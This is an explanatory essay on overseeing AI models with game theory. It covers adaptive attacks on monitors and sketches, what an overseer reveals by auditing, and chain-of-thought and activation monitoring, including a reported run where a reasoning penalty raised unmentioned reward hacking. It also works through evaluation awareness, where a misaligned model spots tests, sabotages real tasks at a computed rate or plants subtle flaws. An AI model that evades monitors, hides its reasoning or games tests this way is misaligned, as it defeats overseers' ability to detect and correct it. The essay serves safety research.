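The figure of 4.74 is the harmonic number *H*₆₄, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/64. Fiat and colleagues proved that no randomised algorithm with *k* slots can do better than *H*ₖ against an oblivious opponent. When the program can use any number of pages, the marking algorithm guarantees 2*H*ₖ, or about 9.5 for 64 slots. McGeoch and Sleator later found a more complicated algorithm that achieves *H*ₖ exactly.

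Against an adaptive online opponent, the best ratio is 64. Evicting a random page at each fault achieves this ratio, which follows from a general result proved by Coppersmith, Doyle and colleagues (1990) in *Random Walks on Weighted Graphs, and Applications to On-line Algorithms*. Albers (2003), in *Online algorithms*, credits Raghavan and Snir with proving that no lower ratio is possible.

In paging, the opponent uses 65 pages and always requests the one missing from the algorithm's fast memory, so the algorithm faults on every request. To serve the same requests with fewer faults, the opponent considers 64 possible fast memories. All of them hold the page it requested last, and each lacks a different one of the other 64 pages. The next request causes a fault in exactly one of these memories, which then evicts the previously requested page. All 64 now hold the new page and each still lacks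 a different one of the others, so every later request also causes exactly one fault among them. If the opponent picks one of the 64 at random at the start and uses it throughout, it faults on average once every 64 requests.

The product bound can also be exact, as it is for random eviction. Random eviction has a ratio of 64 against an adaptive online opponent, and the best ratio any rule can achieve against an oblivious opponent is 4.74, so the theorem allows random eviction a ratio of at most 64 × 4.74 ≈ 304 against an adaptive offline opponent. Ben-David and colleagues report that such an opponent can force this ratio. Evicting the least recently used page keeps the ratio at 64 even against that opponent, so an overseer who expects the strongest opponent should prefer this predictable rule here.

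### Summaries of long streams

An overseer that can't store everything a model does may keep a running summary instead. A *streaming algorithm* reads a long sequence, keeps much less than all of it in memory, and gives an approximate answer whenever someone asks. Many such algorithms use a *linear sketch*, which multiplies a list of *n* numbers by a random matrix and stores only the *r* resulting numbers. These can be used to estimate the list's Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

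Since *r* is smaller than *n*, some very different lists have the same sketch and get the same answer. Someone who writes the lists without knowing the matrix is very unlikely to find such lists, but earlier answers give information about the matrix. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that every linear sketch, even one with unlimited computing power, fails after a number of adaptive queries polynomial in *r*, unless it stores almost as many numbers as the original list. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (2025) extends the result to sketches that use whole numbers of limited size, as real computers do.

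Other kinds of algorithm can do better, but Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2021), in *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming*, proved that robustness sometimes requires far more memory. For every number *w*, they construct a problem that an algorithm can solve with memory on the order of (log *w*)² if the stream is fixed in advance. If an opponent can adapt the stream to earlier answers, every algorithm needs at least *w*. For *w* around a million, that is roughly 400 units of memory against a million, ignoring constant factors.

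General methods can make an oblivious algorithm robust, but they multiply its memory by about √λ. Here λ is the *flip number*, the largest number of times the correct answer can change by more than the allowed error. Suppose an algorithm counts how many different items it has seen, up to a million, with an error of 10%. The count only grows, so it can rise by 10% at most 145 times, and making the algorithm robust takes about 12 times the memory. If the answer can swing up and down at every step of a million-step stream, the factor is closer to 1,000. The problem in Kaplan and colleagues' proof shows that no general method can do much better than √λ.

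One of these repairs uses *differential privacy*, a way of publishing statistics about a database while revealing very little about any single record. Here, the protected records are the algorithm's random numbers. The overseer runs many copies of the algorithm, each with separate random numbers, and publishes a noisy version of their median. Each answer then reveals little about any one copy, and the total revealed grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of answers. An overseer who instead switched to a fresh copy after every change would need 145 copies in the counting example.

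With privacy noise, a linear sketch of *r* numbers can answer about *r*² adaptive queries at a fixed accuracy, or roughly a million for *r* = 1,000. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) proves that no linear sketch can do better by more than logarithmic factors, even if whoever runs it knows the opponent's method, remembers every earlier query and changes the way of answering each time. After about *r*² queries, the opponent can force a run of answers in which almost half are wrong. More accurate answers reveal more, so if the estimates have to be within about 1/√*r* of the truth (3% for *r* = 1,000), about *r* queries are enough for the attack.

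These numbers do not apply to a monitor built from a language model, because it is not a linear sketch. But the sketches show that a system can be right on almost every input written in advance and still be wrong on almost half of those an opponent chooses after seeing its answers.

### Regret when the model reacts

An overseer that adjusts its audits from experience often has a guarantee about *regret*, which is its total loss minus the loss it would have had by taking the best single action throughout, given the same events. This comparison makes sense if the events would have happened whatever the overseer did, but an adaptive model might have behaved differently if the overseer had acted differently.

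In the one-task game from earlier, the overseer loses 0.1 for auditing honest work and 1 for missing sabotage. Suppose the model sabotages a task exactly when the overseer skipped the audit before it. An overseer who always audits loses 0.1 per task and never finds sabotage. Regret also grows by 0.1 per task, because it compares this loss with the zero loss from skipping every audit while the model's actions stay the same. But this model would respond to skipped audits with sabotage, so an overseer who never audited would lose 1 per task.

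*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposed *policy regret* to fix this. Policy regret compares the overseer's loss with what the overseer would have lost if it had taken one action throughout and the opponent had reacted to that. In the example, an overseer that always audits has no policy regret.

No algorithm can guarantee a useful bound on policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. Suppose the overseer chooses between two monitors for each task, and the opponent knows which one the overseer is more likely to start with. If the overseer does start with it, the opponent causes a loss of 1 on every later task, and otherwise it causes none. The overseer therefore makes an irreversible mistake on the first task at least half the time, so its expected policy regret is at least about half the number of tasks.

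If the opponent reacts only to the last *m* choices, the overseer can keep policy regret *sublinear*, so the average regret per task shrinks towards zero. The overseer divides the *T* tasks into blocks and repeats one action throughout each block, so that only the first *m* tasks of a block reflect the opponent's reaction to actions from earlier blocks. Longer blocks reduce the number of tasks affected but give the overseer fewer chances to learn. The best block length gives policy regret on the order of *T*^(2/3), compared with √*T* for ordinary regret against an oblivious opponent.

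For a million tasks and a memory of one choice, policy regret is on the order of 10,000, or 0.01 per task. The same tradeoff with a memory of 1,000 choices gives about 0.1 per task. An overseer can enforce a short memory by clearing the model's working memory often, as long as the model can't leave itself notes.

### When the evaluator learns from the answers

People who test AI systems adapt too. Suppose an evaluator uses 10,000 labelled transcripts to measure the accuracy of different sabotage detectors. For any one detector fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a chance of at most 2*e*⁻⁵⁰ that its measured accuracy is off by more than five percentage points. The evaluator could therefore test more than 10²⁰ such detectors and still be 95% sure that every result was within five points of the truth.

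This guarantee fails if the evaluator uses earlier results to design the next detector. Suppose the evaluator tests 1,000 detectors that guess at random. Each scores close to 50%, and the luckiest scores about 51.6%. The evaluator then reverses the verdicts of every detector that scored below 50% and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The combined detector scores about 60% on the test transcripts but is right only half the time on new ones.

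The study of this problem is called *adaptive data analysis*. The simplest remedy is to use fresh transcripts for each question, but 10,000 transcripts would support only eight questions at the same accuracy and confidence. Adding noise to the results allows more questions. Cohen and Stemmer note that privacy-based methods can answer *Q* adaptive questions with error ε from about √*Q*/ε² cases, so doubling the test set allows about four times as many questions. A newer method by Lyu needs about √*Q*/ε + 1/ε⁴ cases. With a million cases and an error of five percentage points, it raises the number of questions from about 6 million to nearly 2 billion. Both estimates ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

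Kaplan and colleagues cite the result that, under standard assumptions about encryption, no computationally efficient method can answer more than about *n*² adaptive questions from *n* cases. A method with unlimited computing power could answer exponentially many. Their streaming problem is a version of this task in which the early items are data and the later ones are questions about them.

### Limited attempts and limited feedback

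Suppose testers write 300 attempts to get sabotage past a monitor, run them all and see no failures. They can be 95% confident that the monitor fails on less than 1% of attempts of this kind. That result certifies only the oblivious case, because no attempt depended on how the monitor handled an earlier one. A model that sees which of its attempts the monitor flags can move to a kind of attempt that the testers never wrote. (A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, which is a separate problem.)

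One reply is that no real opponent gets unlimited attempts or sees every answer. The bounds support this reply, but they also show that the guarantee depends on the size of the budget. For a sketch of *r* numbers at a fixed accuracy, the approximate limits are these:

| How the opponent makes its queries | Queries the sketch can withstand |
|---|---|
| All fixed in advance | Exponentially many in *r* |
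| In batches, with far fewer than *r*/log *r* batches and no answers until a batch ends | More than any fixed power of *r* |
| One at a time, with a standard estimator | About *r* |
| One at a time, with the best possible defence | About *r*² |

The second row comes from Hardt and Woodruff, who pointed out that a sketch can use a separate block of its numbers for each batch. Delaying answers can therefore protect an overseer far more than adding noise to them. The third row combines two results in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026). The first is that a common random sketch stays accurate for about *r* adaptive queries, even if the opponent sees all *r* stored numbers. The second is that about *r* queries are enough to break estimators that use only the sketch's norm. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) lists similar linear limits for the standard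 versions of two widely used sketches.

In the paging example, an opponent might get to look at fast memory only a few times per phase. A look helps the opponent most early in the phase, when a blind guess is least likely to find the missing page. With *j* looks, the marking algorithm's expected number of faults is *j* + *H*₆₄₋ⱼ. That is 4.7 with no looks, 14.6 with ten and 64 with 63, so each early look adds almost a full fault.

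Giving shorter answers also limits what an opponent can learn. If the evaluator with 10,000 transcripts reports only whether a detector passed a threshold, 66 adaptive questions are safe, compared with eight when each question needs fresh transcripts. Across all possible sequences of 66 yes-or-no answers, the opponent could ask fewer than 2⁶⁶ different questions, and the bound for fixed questions covers more than 10²⁰. The safe number of adaptive questions is much smaller than 10²⁰ because each additional yes-or-no answer doubles the number of possible questions.

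Some guarantees stay the same when the opponent can adapt in limited ways. *Randomization Helps in Online Graph Exploration* (Baligács, Hazła and Volk, 2026) studies an agent that must visit every point on an unknown ring and return to the start. The best deterministic competitive ratio is about 1.366, and the paper's randomised algorithm achieves 1.315 against an oblivious opponent. The same bound holds if the opponent can change the unexplored part of the ring in limited ways as the agent moves.

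A claim that real opponents are too limited to exploit a monitor needs figures for how many attempts the model gets, how much each answer reveals and how soon the model sees it. Testers can then run adaptive attacks with at least the same budget. The results give only a lower bound on what the best opponent could do, because another opponent might use the budget better.

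## What does the overseer give away by acting on what it knows?

A model can learn about its overseer from the overseer's actions as well as from a monitor's answers. If the overseer always audits where it has private reason for suspicion, the model soon learns where those places are. In the 1960s, while studying arms control negotiations, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much of its private information a player should reveal through its actions. They analyzed a *repeated game with incomplete information on one side*, in which two players play the same zero-sum game many times. Only one player knows which game it is, and the other tries to infer it from that player's moves.

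### A detector that works in one place

Suppose a model sabotages either code or data in every round, and the overseer can point a detector at one of them. The detector works on code only (state A) or on data only (state B). The overseer knows which, and the model knows only that the two states are equally likely. The overseer gets 1 for each catch and 0 otherwise:

| | State A, code sabotaged | State A, data sabotaged | State B, code sabotaged | State B, data sabotaged |
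|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector on data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After each round the model sees where the detector pointed, but not whether it found anything. The overseer repairs the damage quietly.

In a single round, the overseer should point the detector at the target where it works. The model can't tell which target that is, so it picks the wrong one half the time and the overseer averages 1/2. But in the next round, the model knows where the detector pointed and sabotages the other target. If the overseer keeps using its knowledge openly, it gets nothing after the first round, so its expected total over 100 rounds is still 1/2.

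If the overseer instead ignores what it knows and points the detector at random, it averages one catch every four rounds, or 25 over 100 rounds. The model learns nothing, because the detector's movements look the same in both states. The overseer can add a quarter of a catch on average by using its knowledge in the last round, when the model can no longer respond.

No plan does much better in the long run. Over *n* rounds, the overseer's average can't exceed 1/4 + 1/(4√*n*), which is 0.275 for 100 rounds and 0.2525 for 10,000. Suppose the model tracks the probability of state A and plays its best mix for that probability. The overseer's gain from using its knowledge in a round is then exactly half the expected size of the shift in the model's belief. Because the belief starts at 1/2 and can't move past certainty, the expected squares of all its shifts add up to at most 1/4. The total gain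 therefore grows no faster than √*n*, so the average gain per round shrinks toward zero.

Quiet repairs matter because a model that notices it has been caught learns from the first catch where the detector works, and can avoid that target for good. The overseer then makes at most one catch in the whole game, whatever its strategy.

### The theorem

Let *p* be the probability the model assigns to state A. The *non-revealing value*, *u*(*p*), is the value of a single round in which both sides know only *p* about the state. The overseer can guarantee this value in each round by ignoring its private knowledge. In the detector game, *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1/4 at *p* = 1/2.

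The function cav *u* is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*. If the graph of *u* were a row of hills, cav *u* would be a string pulled tight over them, following the ground on the peaks and running straight across the valleys. Aumann and Maschler proved that as the number of rounds grows, the informed player's value per round approaches cav *u*(*p*).

The overseer can reach this figure with a single random choice. Suppose *u* is lower at *p* than at the beliefs *p*₁ and *p*₂ on either side of it. The overseer picks one of two signals, with odds that depend on the true state, so that one signal moves the model's belief to *p*₁ and the other moves it to *p*₂. From then on the overseer ignores what it knows and earns *u*(*p*₁) or *u*(*p*₂) in every round. It can't do better, because the model's belief can shift only so much in total. In almost every round, the overseer's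 actions therefore reveal almost nothing, and it earns about *u* at the model's current belief. Those beliefs average out to *p*, and cav *u*(*p*) is the highest average of *u* that such beliefs allow.

In the detector game, *u* is concave, so cav *u* equals *u* and the overseer's knowledge does not improve its long-run average payoff.

### Telling everything, or telling half

If *u* has a valley instead, the overseer should act on what it knows. Suppose the overseer has to open one of two gateways in each round, and one of them has a flaw. The model attacks one gateway, and the overseer loses 1 if that gateway is both flawed and open. An overseer who opens a gateway at random loses 1/4 per round on average. One who knows where the flaw is can open the sound gateway every time. The model soon learns which gateway is flawed, but it can't exploit the flaw because that gateway stays closed.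 Here *u*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), and cav *u* is 0 everywhere.

Sometimes the overseer does best by revealing part of what it knows. Suppose it has laid a trap on route 1 or route 2, with equal probability. The overseer gets 4 if the model attacks the trapped route and 0 if it attacks the other. The model can instead attack a server, which the overseer protects with setting 1 or setting 2. In that case, the overseer gets 2 if the setting's number matches the trapped route's and loses 2 if it doesn't.

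If the model knows where the trap is, it attacks the other route and the overseer gets 0. If the overseer's settings reveal nothing, the model attacks the server and the overseer again averages 0. The overseer can do better by choosing the matching setting with probability 3/4 at the start and keeping that setting throughout. A model that sees setting 1 then believes with probability 3/4 that the trap is on route 1. On average, attacking route 1 would give the overseer 3, attacking route 2 would give it 1, and attacking the server would give it 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1, so the overseer now averages at least 1 per round.

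| Game | Knowledge ignored | Knowledge fully revealed | Best long-run result per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Gateways | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Trap | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Real overseers seldom know the state for certain. *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) extends the theorem to a player who has only a noisy signal of the state. It treats the signal as if it were the state, which limits how far the player can move the other side's belief. In the trap game, an overseer whose evidence about the trap is right 75% of the time does as well as one who is certain, because the certain overseer would act as if its evidence were only that accurate anyway. With evidence that is right 60% of the time, the overseer gets 0.4.

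Lehrer and Rosenberg show that Blackwell's ranking also holds here, so one signal is at least as good as another in every such repeated game exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. There are no other general laws, because if a player knows only which group of states contains the true one, the long-run value of that knowledge can follow any pattern in which finer groups are never worth less.

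### Persuading a model that responds to incentives

*Bayesian persuasion*, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, applies the same construction to a one-off decision between parties whose interests need not be opposed. A sender commits to a rule for disclosing what it will learn, and a receiver updates its belief and acts in its own interest. If *v*(*p*) is the sender's payoff when the receiver holds belief *p*, the best disclosure rule gives the sender cav *v*(*p*).

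Suppose the overseer will audit three tasks in ten. The model gains 1 from undetected sabotage and loses 1 if caught, so it works honestly whenever it thinks the chance of an audit is at least 50%. The overseer can attach warnings to tasks before the model starts.

| What the overseer discloses | Honest work | Sabotage caught | Sabotage missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Warnings on the audited tasks only | 30% | 0% | 70% |
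| Warnings on the audited tasks and 3/7 of the others | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Under the last rule, the overseer audits half of the tasks that carry a warning, which is just enough to deter the model. Accurate warnings don't reduce successful sabotage at all, because the model also learns from them which tasks are safe to sabotage.

This result requires the overseer to commit to a rule for issuing warnings, just as publishing an audit rate requires it to commit to that rate. Once the model trusts the warnings, the overseer has an incentive to put them on everything. A model that expects this will ignore them, and the overseer will again miss 70%.

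### A signal that changes when someone uses it

In all these games, only the other side's belief changes, and the overseer's source of knowledge stays as good as it was. Overseers of AI models can't count on this. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a *chain of thought*, and a monitor can search that text for signs of misbehaviour. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to watch o3-mini, a stronger model, for *reward hacking*, or earning a high score through shortcuts without doing the intended work. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

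A developer could go further and penalise the model in training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. The same researchers found that this can help under light optimisation, but Google has since reported a case in which it went badly. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

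During training, the model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This is one comparison between small runs, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

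An overseer who tracked only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The reasoning also became a worse signal for every later use. Suppose one solution in ten takes a shortcut, and a monitor catches every shortcut that the reasoning mentions. Of the solutions that pass the monitor, 1.2% contain a shortcut at the start of the run and 3.9% at the end. Deleting 28% of the early flags at random would reproduce the later signal, so the later signal is a garbling of the earlier one in Blackwell's terms.

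This doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything. Training makes penalised outputs rarer, and a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention escapes this part of the penalty, whatever the reason for the omission. If training cuts the odds of a mentioned shortcut relative to an unmentioned one to a quarter, the share of shortcuts that go unmentioned rises from 11.2% to 33.5%. That is close to what Google saw, and it doesn't require the model to plan anything. Whether the model meant to hide its shortcuts matters less for a worst-case guarantee than for predicting what it will do elsewhere.

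Written reasoning can become misleading even when nobody penalises talk of shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on open models. Some of these experiments used a *KL penalty*, a standard training term that keeps a model's outputs close to the original model's. With that penalty, the model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described solving the problem properly. One plausible explanation is that honest-looking reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written.

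Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) had warned of such effects in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models had little ability to shape their reasoning on request. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this ability. Better base models and some architectural changes also let models do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI calls measures of both abilities imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

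Developers can miss such a change if they have no test for it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its written reasoning unusually well, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist.

### Monitors that read internal activity

If a model writes down less of its reasoning, an overseer can try to read the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes while producing its output. The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that looks for one pattern in those numbers. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes built from the difference between average activations in simple, made-up coding examples. Goodfire tested three leading open models on three common benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs. The probes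 caught cases that monitors of written reasoning had missed, including some unlike the coding examples.

A probe finds only what its designer thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a more open-ended tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the resulting texts carry enough information to recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

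The researchers tested whether the texts reflect something the model uses. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to be planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, turned the edited text back into an activation and fed the difference into the model. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly.

The tool's main flaw is that its text contains made-up claims. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, it might name a king the passage never mentions. The training objective requires only that the second copy can rebuild the activation from the text, not that the text is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the themes are usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring points. The text is good enough for an investigator looking for leads,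 but an automatic block based on one sentence of it is hard to justify.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that, as of December, Anthropic runs monitors in production that are based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey adds that the need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

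What happened in Google's run could also happen with these monitors. If a developer penalised the activity a probe detects, training could favour ways of taking shortcuts that the probe doesn't detect. Hidden activity is harder for a model to shape on request than its written words, but training changes that activity directly.

### When to measure and when to act

A monitoring signal prevents harm only if it leads to action. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to trigger automated safeguards or human review. The overseer therefore has to decide when acting on a signal is worth the information it reveals.

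Acting is more favourable when the stakes are high and few rounds remain. In the detector game, suppose the current round is worth *s* ordinary rounds and *r* ordinary rounds will follow. Using the knowledge now earns *s*/2 and nothing afterwards. Hiding it until the last round earns *s*/4 + (*r* + 1)/4. Acting now is the better of the two plans if *s* is greater than *r* + 1, so with 20 rounds to come, the current round must be worth more than 21 ordinary rounds. An overseer who sees signs of a catastrophic act should stop it even if this exposes the monitor. For a minor shortcut, a quiet repair may be better than a visible block.

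The overseer also gives away more when the model can learn from its response. Blocking one output in ordinary use leaves the model's weights unchanged, and if the model keeps no memory of the block, it reveals little to it. A penalty in training acts on the weights thousands of times. In Google's run, the silent share of shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the number of silent shortcuts would fall only if the total number of shortcuts fell by more than 69%. The solutions from that run showed no sign of any fall in the total. Dragan and Popa present the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

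An overseer can also act on the cause of the problem and leave the model's signals alone. Goodfire suggests using probes to find faulty or impossible tasks that encourage cheating, and fixing them before training continues. This removes the reward for both silent and visible shortcuts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Texts drawn from its activations led the researchers to faulty training data with translated prompts but untranslated replies. Goodfire's other suggestion, pausing runs in which a probe detects cheating, is riskier. If training drops those runs but still rewards cheating that the probe missed, it selects for cheating the probe can't detect.

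A developer who trains on one signal needs another that they keep out of training, or they can't tell better behaviour from better concealment. In Google's run, the held-out signal came from examining the solutions themselves. Even a held-out signal gradually becomes less useful if people use it to choose between models. Picking the best of eight training runs by its score passes on at most three bits of information, since eight is 2³, and doing this every week for a year passes on up to 156 bits.

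## What can tests show if the model may know it is being tested?

Developers test a model before deploying it, but the conclusions they draw hold only if the model behaves in deployment much as it did in the tests. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make its behavior differ between the two. In game-theoretic terms, the model may observe whether it is in a test or in deployment before it acts.

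*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a game about a coding assistant. A company gives the assistant 1,000 test tasks. If the company finds no sabotage, it lets people use the assistant for 10,000 real tasks. Sabotage means deliberately writing code with a security hole, and we assume for now that the company always notices it in a test. The company considers the assistant equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned assistant never sabotages anything, while a misaligned one wants to sabotage real tasks.

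### The same thousand tests under three assumptions

Suppose first that a misaligned model sabotages each task with a fixed probability of 1%, both in tests and in real use. It passes all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. An aligned model always passes, so if the odds of misalignment were even before testing, passing every test lowers them to about 1 in 23,000. Kovařík and colleagues call this argument the naive safety case.

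If the model always recognises a test, a misaligned model works honestly through all 1,000 tests and then sabotages all 10,000 real tasks. An aligned model also passes every test, so the odds that the model is misaligned stay even, no matter how many tests the company runs. The tests still show that the model is able to write secure code, but not whether it will do so on real tasks.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode. Such behaviour can also arise without anyone designing it. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment on digital organisms in which researchers tried to prevent fast replication by checking for it during particular episodes. The population evolved to replicate fast at all other times.

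The third possibility is that test tasks look exactly like real ones and the model carries no memory from one task to the next. It then has to use a single sabotage probability *p* throughout. Let it gain 1 for each real task it sabotages and 0 otherwise, including when the company rejects it. Its expected payoff is

(1 − *p*)^1000 × 10,000*p*.

The first factor is the chance of passing, and the second is the number of real tasks the model sabotages if it passes. The derivative is proportional to (1 − *p*)^999 × [(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*], so the product is largest at *p* = 1/1,001. At that rate, the model passes with probability (1,000/1,001)^1000, or about 37%, and then sabotages about 10 of the 10,000 real tasks. Including the cases where it fails, it sabotages about 3.7 real tasks on average.

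A model that passes now has a 27% chance of being misaligned (0.37 divided by 1.37). More tests do not lower that figure, because a misaligned model responds by sabotaging less often. With *N* tests, it sabotages at a rate of 1/(*N* + 1), which keeps its chance of passing close to 1/*e*, or 37%. Extra tests do limit the damage, which averages about 10,000/(*e* × *N*) sabotaged tasks, so doubling the tests halves it.

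In this information structure, 3.7 is a guarantee because no other value of *p* leads to more damage on average. A model with different goals would do less damage. If each honest real task were worth more to the model than 1/1,001 of a sabotaged one, its best strategy would be never to sabotage. If each honest task were as bad for the model as a sabotaged one is good, it would sabotage about half of all tasks and practically never pass the tests.

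The 27%, by contrast, depends on the model knowing the number of tests. A model that expects 1,000 tests and faces 3,000 passes only about 5% of the time. The company can't rely on the model making that mistake, just as an overseer with a flawed audit rule can't rely on the model not discovering the flaw.

### Forgetting by design

A player who may forget what it earlier knew or did has *imperfect recall*. In the third version of the game, the deployed model can't remember whether it has already been tested. Piccione and Rubinstein made such problems famous in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), with the example of an absent-minded driver. The driver is on a road with two exits that look the same and can't remember having passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1.

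A driver who cannot tell two exits apart gets 0 for leaving at the first, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for staying on the road. Always leaving therefore gives 0 and never leaving gives 1, but leaving at each exit with probability 1/3 gives an average of 2/3 × 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 2/3 × 1 = 4/3. This is the evaluation game with one test and one real task, where the first exit is the test, the second is the real task, and leaving the road is sabotage. A lone decision maker who remembers everything never needs to randomise, as *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out, but a forgetful one may have to.

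Piccione and Rubinstein's puzzle is that the driver may want to abandon the plan on reaching an exit. Under the plan, any exit the driver meets is the first with probability 3/5. A driver who takes that probability as fixed and recalculates would leave with probability 2/3. Game theorists have disagreed about whether this reasoning is sound. The disagreement affects the prediction that a model passes 37% of the time, since a model that recalculated like this driver would choose a different rate, but the bound of 3.7 holds for every rate.

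*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows how a principal can use an AI's forgetting to oversee it. The principal can't restrict the AI's options or punish it, but can run the task in simulation and hide from the AI whether a given task is real. By committing to a testing rule, the principal can screen out some misaligned AIs and discipline the behaviour of others. The evaluation game with a thousand tests builds on this model.

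Being able to recognise tests can even hurt the misaligned model if the company knows about this ability. Suppose a real task done honestly is worth 1 to the company and a sabotaged one is worth −10. If the model can't recognise tests, the company gains nearly 10,000 from using any model that passes. If the model can always recognise them, using it brings the company an average of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100,000 = −45,000, so the company leaves it switched off. The company loses a useful tool, and the misaligned model's expected payoff falls from 3.7 to 0. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives another game in which perfect recall for one player leaves both worse off. If the company doesn't know that the misaligned model can recognise tests, the model gets the full 10,000.

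### When some tasks give themselves away

Real tests probably lie between these extremes, with some tasks that contain a clear clue and many that contain none. Kovařík and colleagues take up this case from Chen and colleagues' work. Let *t* be the share of tests that the model can recognise for certain, and *d* the share of real tasks that it can. A misaligned model works honestly on a recognised test and sabotages a recognised real task. It only has to decide how often to sabotage when it sees no clue. If it does so with probability *x*, its expected payoff is

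[1 − (1 − *t*)*x*]^1000 × 10,000[*d* + (1 − *d*)*x*].

Suppose only tests contain clues, and the model recognises 90% of them. Its best *x* is then about 1%. It again passes 37% of the time, but now sabotages about 100 real tasks. The recognised tests add no protection, so the company is only as well protected as it would be with 100 tests.

If only real tasks contain clues, the outcome is worse. Once *d* reaches 1/1,001, the best *x* is 0, so the model works honestly whenever it is unsure and waits for a task it knows is real. With clues in 1% of real tasks, it passes every test and then sabotages 100 tasks. A million tests would not help, because more tests make waiting more attractive.

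| What a misaligned model can tell | Chance of passing | Sabotaged tasks after a pass | Average sabotaged tasks | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant: fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 | 0.004% |
| Nothing | 37% | 10 | 3.7 | 27% |
| Recognises 90% of tests | 37% | 100 | 37 | 27% |
| Recognises 1% of real tasks | 100% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Recognises everything | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |

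A model that can recognise one real task in a hundred is a bigger problem than one that can recognise nine tests in ten. A company therefore needs to check whether real tasks contain anything that no test does, such as news from after the tests were written, as well as whether its tests look artificial. It can then add similar material to the tests or keep such material out of real tasks.

Auditing real work avoids the problem because a model that knows a task is real cannot infer from this whether the overseer will audit it. The earlier audit games therefore apply. But the overseer may find the sabotage only after someone has used the code.

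### Harm that passes for honest work

The analysis so far assumes that the company notices every act of sabotage in a test. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, *pretend*, which serves the misaligned model's goals as well as possible while remaining indistinguishable from honest work to the evaluator. A misaligned model then never works honestly, because pretending is just as safe and serves its goals better.

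Suppose a subtle flaw is worth 1% as much to the model as an open security hole. That is above the threshold of 1/1,001, so the model never risks open sabotage. It passes every test and plants a subtle flaw in every real task. Together, these flaws are worth as much to it as 100 open holes. A perfect test record would then be evidence only about the kinds of harm the evaluator can recognise.

An aligned model can also fail the tests through honest mistakes. If it accidentally writes insecure code in one task out of a thousand, it passes all the tests only 37% of the time. A misaligned model that sabotages at its best rate passes equally often, so the odds that a model is aligned are still even after it passes. The company could tolerate a few failures, but a misaligned model that knew this could sabotage more often.

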